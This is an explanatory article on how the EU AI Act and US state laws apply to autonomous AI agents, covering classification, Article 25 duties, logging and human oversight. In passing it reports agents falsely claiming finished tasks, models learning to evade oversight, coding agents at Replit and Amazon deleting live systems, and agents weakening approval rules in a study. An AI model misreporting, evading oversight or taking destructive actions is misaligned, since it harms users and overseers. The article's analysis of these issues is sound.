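# Can AI laws written around models and fixed uses cover autonomous agents? The EU AI Act and US state laws

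## What these laws regulate, what an agent is, and how a law can be updated

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The United States has no federal counterpart, but several states have passed their own laws. Laws in California and New York cover the most powerful models, and others in Colorado and California cover software that helps make decisions about people. These laws define their scope by the kind of model, the amount of computing used to train it, or the use for which a company offers the product.

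AI agents do not fit neatly into those categories. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, with limited human direction. Agents came into wide use in 2025, after the text of the AI Act was final. Lawyers and regulators have since disagreed over how far the existing categories cover agents, and over whether the procedures for updating the law are fast enough to close any gaps.

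### An agent and its parts

An AI office assistant that reads a manager's mail, searches the web and sends messages is built around a general-purpose language model, the kind that answers questions in a chat window. The model by itself only produces text. Everything else in the assistant is software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, describes agents as general-purpose models with scaffolding on top.

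Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find out whether a supplier's safety certificate is still valid and, if not, to request a new one. The software passes this request to the model with a list of available tools. The model returns text in an agreed format that names a tool and its input, such as a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model's next outputs specify a web search of the certifier's register and then a message to the supplier. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer. Lawyers and engineers call this use of outside software "tool use". Memory consists of notes that the software keeps between sessions and feeds back to the model. Passwords and settings determine what the assistant is permitted to do. The software holds the login to the mail account, and its developers decide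 whether a message goes out at once or waits for the manager's approval.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits that set agents apart from other AI systems. An agent splits a goal into smaller tasks, calls external tools, takes intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The office assistant has all five. The fourth matters most for the law, because a mistake in a chat window usually does harm only once somebody relies on it, whereas a mistaken message sent by the assistant has already reached the supplier.

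The same model can run both the chat window and the assistant. Giving the model access to a mailbox does not change its training, so a rule based only on training treats the two products the same. A rule based on the product's declared use has a different problem, because the manager may ask the assistant to arrange a lunch and rank job applicants on the same day.

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, and that the legislature regulated AI systems by what they do so that it would not have to rewrite the law for every new design. The European Commission similarly says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act, that agents are not a separate legal category, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system.

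An agent therefore involves two sets of rules and often three parties. Suppose one company trains a model, a software firm builds an office assistant on it, and an accountancy practice gives the assistant to its staff. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and falls under Chapter V of the Act. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the heavy duties of Chapter III apply to it only if the system is high-risk. The accountancy practice is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system.

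### The categories in the statutes

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions behind the EU categories. The table lists them alongside the two main categories in state law. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer used to train a model.

| Category | Law | What falls into it | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | A machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | June 2024 |
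| General-purpose AI (GPAI) model | EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | A model that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems | June 2024 |
| GPAI model with systemic risk | EU AI Act, Article 51 | A GPAI model in the most capable class, presumed so above 10^25 operations of training compute or designated by the Commission | June 2024 |
| High-risk AI system | EU AI Act, Article 6 | A system that belongs to certain regulated products, or that its provider intends for a listed use | June 2024 |
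| Frontier model | California and New York law | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | 2025 |
| Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) | California and Colorado law | Technology that processes personal data to make or support decisions about people | 2025 (California), 2026 (Colorado) |

High-risk classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3 ties to what the provider states in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs and software that scores borrowers as examples of high-risk uses. Nine practices fall above that level and are banned, while most systems below it carry only transparency duties or none. The duties usually begin when a system or model is placed on the market, meaning that a provider first makes it available in the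 EU.

The text of the EU AI Act was complete by June 2024. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI followed with Operator, an agent that carried out tasks in a web browser. In June 2025 Anthropic described a trial in which Claude had run a small vending business in its office. The Act therefore came before the widespread use of agents, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says. The paper also places the Act before the development of agents, but in the spring of 2023 hobbyists were already running AutoGPT, a program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 plan and carry out its own steps. The drafters also had some idea of agents, since the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and tool use when it decides whether to designate the model as a systemic risk.

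Lawmakers' failure to anticipate agents explains less about the US state laws. California and New York legislators completed their frontier-model laws in 2025, when agents were already on sale, and still chose training compute to determine which models the laws cover.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

Agents are the second technology to test the AI Act's categories, after general-purpose models, which did so while the law was still a draft.

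The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, defined an AI system as software made with one or more techniques from an annexed list. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments from member states, Ireland objected that this definition was so broad that it might cover ordinary automated processes. The proposal sorted systems by use, so a program for screening job applicants would carry strict duties but a spam filter would not. It had no rules for a model that could do both jobs and thousands of others.

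The gap was noticed before ChatGPT was released. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, and others pointed it out in the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the later provisions, so this is a participant's account, but documents from the time confirm that governments were discussing the question before ChatGPT. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which the Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November 2021, contained a new Article 52a on general-purpose systems.

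Uuk presents that text as an early sign that such systems might need their own treatment. The text exempted them. Under Article 52a, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and selling or using one would trigger none of the requirements. This was logical on the draft's own terms, because a law that regulates products by their intended purpose has no basis for regulating one without a particular purpose. In 2022 the French presidency pressed for separate rules instead, and that December the member states agreed on a negotiating position that placed some obligations on providers of general-purpose systems.

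OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and says ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In March 2023 a paper from the Parliament's research service, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), reported scientists' warnings that classifying systems by intended purpose would create a loophole, because the law would regulate particular applications but not the underlying models. A company could have sold a system like the office assistant as general office help and avoided every item on the high-risk list.

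Parliament responded with tiered duties for foundation models, then the usual term for large models that serve many purposes. The vote on 14 June 2023 was 499 in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) summary. General-purpose AI was among the most disputed points in the talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July.

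The resulting Chapter V requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion.

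Uuk counts this history as proof that the legislature could adapt, and it did so within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. But the new duties did not begin to apply until 2 August 2025, 32 months after the launch, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, after 44 months. The legislators could also rewrite any part of their draft in negotiations that were already under way. They lack that advantage with agents, because the law is now finished and adapting it requires one of the procedures for updating it.

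### The routes for updating a law

Seven routes matter here. They differ in who controls them, in whether the result binds anyone, and in speed.

Guidelines are the Commission's published interpretation of the Act. It writes them without a vote in Parliament or Council and can finish in months, though it does not always do so. Guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system came out in February 2025, half a year after the Act entered into force. Those on high-risk classification were still a draft in May 2026. Guidelines indicate how the regulator is likely to act, but they do not bind courts. The Commission's answer about agents on its help site has even less authority, and the Commission calls its views there "only preliminary".

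A code of practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of GPAI models, convenes the drafting, and the Commission and a board of member-state representatives assess the result. Nearly a thousand participants took part in drafting the code for GPAI models, which was published on 10 July 2025, a little over eleven months after the Act entered into force. Uuk values it as a way to raise or revise expectations without amending the law. Its weakness is that providers may decline to sign, though the statutory duties still bind them and they must then show compliance by other means.

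Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that does is presumed compliant, so the standards matter more in practice than their voluntary status suggests. They take years to complete. The Commission first asked for standards under the AI Act in 2023, and by early 2026 only one of the seven main standards that Nannini and colleagues examined, on quality management, had completed its public consultation.

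A delegated act is a binding measure through which the European Commission changes specified parts of a law, using a power granted by that law. According to the Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council. They then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the act enters into force. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or Council opposes this. Either can also revoke the power at any time. Including preparation time, a determined Commission could change the law this way in about a year.

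Delegated acts have a narrow reach, however. The Commission can use them to change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for systemic risk, among other things, but not the definitions in Article 3. In the 2021 proposal, the definition of an AI system relied on the annexed list of techniques, which the Commission was to keep current by delegated act. The legislators replaced that list with a definition broad enough not to need updating. If a court held that some agents fall outside this definition, the Commission could not amend it on its own.

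Agency rulemaking is the nearest American equivalent. A state legislature passes a statute that empowers an agency or the attorney general to fill in the details. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and adopts a final rule, which binds companies as long as it stays within the statute. In California the public has at least 45 days to comment, and the agency must normally finish within a year of its formal notice. Preparatory work before the notice can make the whole process much longer.

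Some laws provide only for a report to the legislature. An official body studies whether the definitions or lists still fit, often every year or two, and recommends changes, which take effect only if legislators act. The EU also has versions of this. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points to Article 57(16) of the AI Act, which requires reports from regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings where companies try out new systems) to recommend revisions of the Act where relevant.

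Legislators can amend any part of these laws, including the definitions. In the EU, the Commission proposes an amendment, and Parliament and Council must agree on the same text. In a US state, the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, but the regulation that amended it, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took only eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Its main purpose was to ease and postpone duties, but it also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and its preamble cites technological developments since 2024 as a reason. Legislators can therefore amend the Act quickly in response to a new use of AI when enough of them want to, though the Omnibus did not create a separate category for agents.

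The way the law is updated determines how it can deal with the office assistant. Guidelines could explain when ranking applicants makes the assistant high-risk. A delegated act could add a new use to the high-risk list. An amendment would be needed to impose a duty on every agent simply because it is an agent.

### Four tests

Applying one of these laws to an agent raises four questions: whether the law's definition covers the agent, whether its duties fit what agents do, whether an update came in time, and whether anyone has enforced the resulting law.

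Whether these laws reach agents depends mostly on their wording. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system, since the definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. But *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture an agent's autonomous actions. The doubt has some basis in the text, which lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs and does not mention actions. However, these are only examples, and it would be odd to cover a system that drafts a message but not one that also sends it. The narrower categories raise harder cases, because an agent may be an AI system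 and still fall outside the high-risk list or run on a model below a computing threshold.

A legal definition can cover an agent but impose duties that do little good. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act presupposes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and well-separated roles for the companies involved. Their example is the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems. Accuracy is easy to measure for a program that labels images, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has no single correct answer to match. In Anthropic's vending trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. The problem was its conduct over weeks more than any one wrong output.

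Nannini and colleagues are more inclined to think that the existing duties address such risks in principle. But they also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This suggests another kind of misfit, though the law may be working as it should. The duty is sensible, but the provider cannot fulfil it and so cannot lawfully put the product on the market until the engineering improves.

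The time an update takes should be measured from the day the problem became publicly visible to the day the changed rule began to apply, because a rule that has only been announced or signed doesn't protect anyone yet. The 32 months between ChatGPT's launch and the EU AI Act's first duties for general-purpose AI are a useful yardstick, though legislators were still drafting the Act when ChatGPT launched. The content of an update matters as well as its date, since a timely update may still weaken the law.

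Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, order a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU has "everything in place", and reports that the first formal requests for information have gone out. Soares also quotes Uuk, who says such requests are not enough on their own. A request opens an inquiry, but a company has been held to a rule only when an authority or a court has ordered it to change something, found a breach or imposed a penalty.

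## Commission guidance on whether and when an agent is high-risk

The European Commission's main statement on agents is a short answer on its help site, the AI Act Service Desk. The Commission considers the definitions of an AI system in Article 3(1) and a GPAI model in Article 3(63) "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the existing rules for systems and models also apply to agents. It highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and warns that providers may have to design safeguards into an agent to comply with them.

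In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues quoted the answer's caveat that these views are "only preliminary", and the Commission kept the caveat when it later added the new dates from the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office has since invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, and the Commission says it may develop further strategies if necessary.

An agent can be an AI system under the Act without its provider having to meet most of the Act's substantive obligations. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of these obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that many agents may not be high-risk.

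### From model to system

Only AI systems can be high-risk under the Act, so the first question is when a model becomes part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, this happens when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. The Commission reasons that agents usually have some form of interface and are therefore "typically" systems. It qualifies the claim because people use the word "agent" for quite different kinds of software.

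In the office assistant example, the software firm made a system when it connected the model to a mailbox and a browser, and the firm must classify that system before selling it.

The law firm Bristows agrees that the definition will almost always cover an agent. It thinks an agent fits the definition better than a chatbot does, because a system influences its environment by using tools. Bristows finds it harder to decide how many AI systems a deployment contains and which tier each belongs to.

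### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is if the system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an independent body. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. An office agent is much more likely to become high-risk the second way. Point 4(a), on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

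Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, which requires at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Employment* page and the draft guidelines behind it give examples for each:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as booking interviews or acknowledging applications by email.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by making a finished text clearer without altering its conclusion.
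- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, as when an employer audits old hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as converting CVs to a common file format.

None of these exceptions applies to a listed system that profiles people, so such a system is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

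Article 6(5) also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. On 19 May 2026 it released the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Most of the draft deals with particular uses, but a few paragraphs bear directly on agents. According to one of these, adding a person to the process does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. Vendors of agents often offer an approval button as a safeguard. Under the draft, the button may help them meet the duty of human oversight but will not remove that duty.

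### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose the manager at the accountancy practice gives the office assistant forty CVs and asks for the best five candidates. The Commission gives a similar example, a tool that produces a "top 5" for recruiters who can overrule it, and classifies that tool as high-risk. A ranking only has to influence the hiring decision appreciably, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. The exceptions do not help either, because the Commission reads them narrowly and excludes scoring and ranking from "narrow procedural task". An assistant that judges applicants' suitability from their CVs is also very likely profiling them, which rules out the exceptions.

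The use is therefore high-risk. Which company carries the provider's duties depends on what the software firm has told its customers.

If the firm's terms or advertising allow customers to use the assistant for hiring, recruitment is part of its intended purpose. The firm is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the accountancy practice is its deployer. The system is high-risk as soon as the firm puts it on the market, even if no customer ever uses it to rank anyone.

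If the firm does not mention hiring, then on a literal reading of the Act hiring is not an intended use, because under Article 3(12) the provider's own documents determine the intended purpose. The general part of the draft guidelines is broader. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ranking CVs is both for an assistant that can read attachments, so under the draft the software firm would be the provider of a high-risk system.

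Under the Commission's draft guidance, a general-purpose system has every purpose that its provider has not ruled out. The Slovenian presidency's 2021 draft took nearly the opposite position, treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose.

The draft does not extend this to every product that could conceivably rank people. In a footnote on recruitment, the Commission says that software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agent sold only to process invoices, even if its vendor never mentioned hiring. The problem arises for vendors that advertise an assistant for any kind of office work.

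A vendor that forbids using its assistant for hiring has not provided a high-risk system if the limits are clear, concrete and the same in all its materials. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote the forbidden use. For example, a vendor that bans recruitment in its terms but shows the assistant shortlisting candidates in a promotional video is still the provider of a high-risk system. Because the test concerns what the vendor publishes, the vendor could apparently pass it even if the assistant still ranks applicants when somebody asks.

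| What the vendor's materials say about hiring | Position of the vendor | Position of the accountancy practice |
|---|---|---|
| They allow it | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| They present a general assistant and do not mention hiring | Provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines; open to dispute under Article 3(12) | Deployer, if the Commission's reading holds |
| The terms forbid it but the marketing promotes it | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
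| They forbid it clearly and consistently | Not the provider of a high-risk system | Probably becomes the provider under Article 25 |

The Commission's reading for the silent vendor is sensible as policy, because otherwise a company could avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely, but its legal basis is less secure. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose, and the Commission accepts that the two are different. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the draft confirms that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. Yet the draft uses foreseeability as a reason to extend the purpose of a general assistant. A vendor could argue in court that the Commission has replaced a definition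 based on what providers specify with one based on what their products can do. The Commission could reply that "suitable for any office task" is itself a specification, and that hiring is an office task. That seems the better argument where the marketing is that broad, but no court has ruled on it.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The accountancy practice is in the most difficult position when the vendor has properly excluded hiring from the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes a provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose AI system, so that the system becomes high-risk. The practice would then take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment, for software it did not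 write.

It is not clear that a single request counts as modifying the intended purpose. The vendor's documents define that purpose, and the manager has not changed them. On a strict reading, the manager has only misused the assistant, so nobody is the provider of a high-risk system. On a looser reading, anyone who puts a system to a new use gives it a new purpose. This would serve the evident aim of Article 25, that somebody should answer for each high-risk system. The looser reading is more convincing if the practice writes a standing instruction to rank every applicant than if one manager asks once. The question seldom came up with older software because turning a spam filter into a recruitment tool took engineering work, whereas a user can give an agent a new task in one sentence.

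The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain when a deployer becomes a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists these and guidance on substantial modification among the guidelines the AI Office was still developing in June 2026.

The Digital Omnibus clarified such a customer's position but did not always improve it. When a deployer becomes the provider, the original vendor normally has to cooperate. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk owes none of this, so the exclusion that keeps the software firm out of the high-risk rules also frees it from having to help such a customer.

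The company that provides a general-purpose agent therefore bears the duties for a high-risk use if it allows that use or, under the draft, if it sells a general assistant without limits. If it consistently excludes the use, it can pass those duties to its customer. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system, and many vendors will presumably follow that advice.

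There is a practical argument for leaving the duties with the vendor. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that could list, read and write files in a simulated office, using 157 sequences of requests. Each sequence began with harmless edits. All except a set of harmless controls later included a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state, for example by weakening an approval rule. The agents made the unsafe change in 44.4 per cent of the scored cases, with rates for individual models between 20.5 and 92.9 per cent.

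The surrounding software also affected the results. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its rate fell to 3.8 per cent, but it also did less of the harmless work. The experiment did not test hiring decisions by ordinary users, so it is weak evidence of how often an assistant would rank applicants unfairly. It supports the view that an agent's safety depends on both its model and the surrounding software. The accountancy practice controls neither, beyond a few settings, so if the law required it to test the assistant, it could do little to fix any problems it found.

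### Agents made of several systems

Many agents consist of several smaller ones. A recruitment product might use one component to extract text from CVs, another to score them and a third to book interviews. Each could have its own documentation, and the text extractor and the booking tool would qualify for an exception if they stood alone.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot separately classify AI systems that form part of a larger one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission treats the combination as a single system, and gives "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" as an example. A recruitment product built this way is high-risk as a whole, and the exceptions for its harmless parts no longer apply. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, welcomes this because it stops providers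 from splitting systems artificially. He considers it especially useful for agentic systems, in which interacting modules share the work.

A component can still keep its exception if it is separable and does not feed outputs into the assessment of an individual case. A calendar tool that books interviews with candidates a person has chosen should qualify. If the tool offers the earliest slots to the candidates with the highest scores, the argument for an exception is much weaker.

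The draft is not fully consistent on this point. A later paragraph denies the exceptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the joint output must influence a decision. Read literally, this would deny the calendar tool an exception merely because an agent calls it. The paragraph also refers back to what is evidently the wrong passage, the one about natural persons rather than the one on linked systems. The Commission probably did not intend a stricter rule for agents, but a company that wants to rely on an exception has reason to ask for a correction.

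Bristows counts systems differently from the Commission. It says an agent that delegates work to specialist sub-agents may be one system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents reach the market independently or serve only as internal components. If the accountancy practice buys a scoring agent from one vendor and a scheduling agent from another and connects them, Bristows' test would suggest two systems, while the Commission's could produce one. The draft's two paragraphs on linked systems don't specify who would be the provider of the combination. The practice is the obvious candidate because it connected the agents, so Article 25 is relevant again.

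The rule on linked systems also depends on intention. It applies where somebody has configured the components for a listed use, or where the linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A general-purpose agent asked to help with recruitment may choose its own steps when it gets the request, such as opening CVs, writing a scoring script and drafting invitations. Because nobody configured that sequence for recruitment in advance, whether it counts as high-risk depends on the purpose of the agent as a whole, and so on how the vendor describes the agent.

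### A draft that came late

The Commission had to issue the classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, fifteen weeks after the deadline. It then extended the consultation by a month. In September 2026 the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented the text as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a July article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

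OpenAI released Operator, its browser agent, in January 2025, and the draft guidelines followed sixteen months later. The delay has not yet deprived anyone of protection, because the duties for systems on the Annex III list do not begin until 2 December 2027, and no authority can hold an agent's provider to them before then. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, so that a company that classifies its product differently will need to have its reasons on file.

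### Whether broad definitions are enough

Scholars disagree about what this shows. One reading is that the law has worked as its drafters intended. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and that its internal design matters little. They sort agents by job, so a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections is high-risk under point 4(a). A customer-service agent built in much the same way mainly triggers transparency duties under the AI Act, unless it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. Legislators did not have to foresee either product or amend the Act to cover it. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with a full inventory of what an agent can do and whom it can affect.

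Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical, because they doubt that a framework built on intended uses suits agents. Two of the three work at The Future Society, which had already concluded in a June 2025 report, quoted by Nannini and colleagues, that the planned technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That criticism concerns the content of the duties, so it would apply even if every agent were classified correctly.

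Nannini and colleagues have the stronger case for agents sold to do a particular job. The recruitment agent is high-risk on any reading, and the rule on linked systems makes it hard for a vendor to avoid that classification by dividing the product into parts. Their scheme works less well for the office assistant, which might be used for recruitment in the morning and accounting in the afternoon. The law is supposed to regulate systems by what they do, but two such assistants could run on the same model with the same tools and rank the same forty CVs, and only one vendor would have the duties of a high-risk provider, because the other had described its product more carefully on its website.

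The draft guidelines close much of this gap by treating an unrestricted assistant as high-risk. However, a court may reject this interpretation, and vendors can avoid it with consistent exclusions. If most vendors exclude every use in Annex III, contracts will be clearer, but the duties will remain with customers who are badly placed to fulfil them. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the Commission, in its guidelines on Article 25, expects vendors to enforce their exclusions as well as publish them.

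Some harmful uses of agents fall outside the high-risk rules however a vendor describes its product. Bisconti and colleagues recount a reported case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, affecting the records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. Writing and deploying ordinary business software is not on the Annex III list, so no reading of "intended purpose" would make such an agent high-risk. Nannini and colleagues' table lists transparency and product-cybersecurity rules as the main ones for coding agents. The Commission could not add ordinary business programming to the list by delegated act, because it can add new uses only within the eight areas Annex III already covers. Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act itself.

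## The high-risk requirements, their missing technical standards and the 2026 postponement

The provider of a high-risk agent must meet technical requirements in Chapter III of the AI Act. These apply to every high-risk system, but several are harder to meet when the system takes many steps on its own. European standards bodies are late with the standards that would explain how to comply, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements, largely because of that delay.

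Suppose a software vendor sells banks an agent that processes loan applications. The agent is high-risk because Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. For each application, it uses tools to take about forty steps, such as reading payslips, querying a credit register, calculating what the applicant can afford, emailing the applicant about missing documents and finally sending an offer or a refusal. A loan officer who oversees fifty applications a day is responsible for 2,000 steps and can check only some of them.

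### Logging

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what it did. For an older credit-scoring program, a record of the applicant's data and the resulting score is mostly enough. The loan agent's log has to cover forty tool calls and their results. Nannini and colleagues think the provider also needs snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Without them, nobody can replay a decision, and if two similar applicants get different answers, the vendor cannot tell whether random variation or a change in the agent's behaviour caused the difference.

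The software around the model should write this log, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The credit register's response is therefore stronger evidence that the loan agent checked the register than the agent's own note.

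Bristows also recommends that the provider record why the agent chose one tool over another. The firm warns that the model's written reasoning is unlikely to be enough, because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour. Article 12 requires a log of events, and a reason may not count as an event, so a log without reasons may well satisfy it. But without recorded reasons, the bank would struggle to explain a refusal to the applicant.

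### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The loan officer does not have to approve all forty steps, because Article 14 requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", as Nannini and colleagues point out. On their reading, a person must approve an action in advance only if the provider's risk analysis shows that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. A query to the credit register may only need to be logged, while a refusal may need approval first because the applicant could lose a house before anyone corrects a mistake.

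Bristows recommends a similar system of tiers. Routine actions run automatically, more significant ones go to a named approver, and the most serious need sign-off or do not run at all. The firm's reason is that busy teams will approve requests without properly checking them if they have to approve every step.

The right steps to review can also differ between applications. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a credit score so close to the bank's cut-off that a small error would change the outcome. The software should send that case to someone with authority over the decision. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on that decision, such as checking the applicant's identity. Nannini and colleagues concede that no existing software provides such graduated, case-by-case oversight.

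Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats halting a system as straightforward, although an agent may have no safe state to return to. If the officer stops the loan agent at step thirty, it may already have sent the applicant three emails. The paper also describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. When an action can't be undone, checking it beforehand does more good than a stop button. Article 14 allows such checks, so it fits agents better than Gardhouse and Oueslati suggest.

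The checks have to work even if the model has learned to evade oversight. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may learn this from examples in its training text or from reinforcement learning that rewarded evasion. Instructing such a model to wait for approval is not enough, so the bank's software has to block the refusal letter until the officer has approved it.

Even a well-placed check may achieve little if the officer has thirty seconds per file. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who fears that human overseers will become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

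### Accuracy and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The bank can test the accuracy of part of the loan agent's work by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Other steps, such as deciding whether to email someone again about a gap in their employment history, have no correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this difficulty with their example of housing assistance.

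It also matters whether the vendor measures accuracy per step or per application. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, the errors are independent and nobody catches them. The chance of getting all forty steps right is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent, so about a third of applications contain at least one mistake. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the agent as 99 per cent accurate. Real agents may do better, because they sometimes correct themselves, or worse, because an early error can cause later ones. A useful standard would have to specify which of the two measures to use.

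Such a standard would have little research to draw on. Nannini and colleagues report that there are almost no validated methods for evaluating how agents behave, especially when several work together. Gardhouse and Oueslati find robustness a more promising measure than accuracy, but they say the Act focuses on technical redundancy, such as backup systems. Backups would not help with gradual failures, which can occur as an agent's objectives shift over weeks of use.

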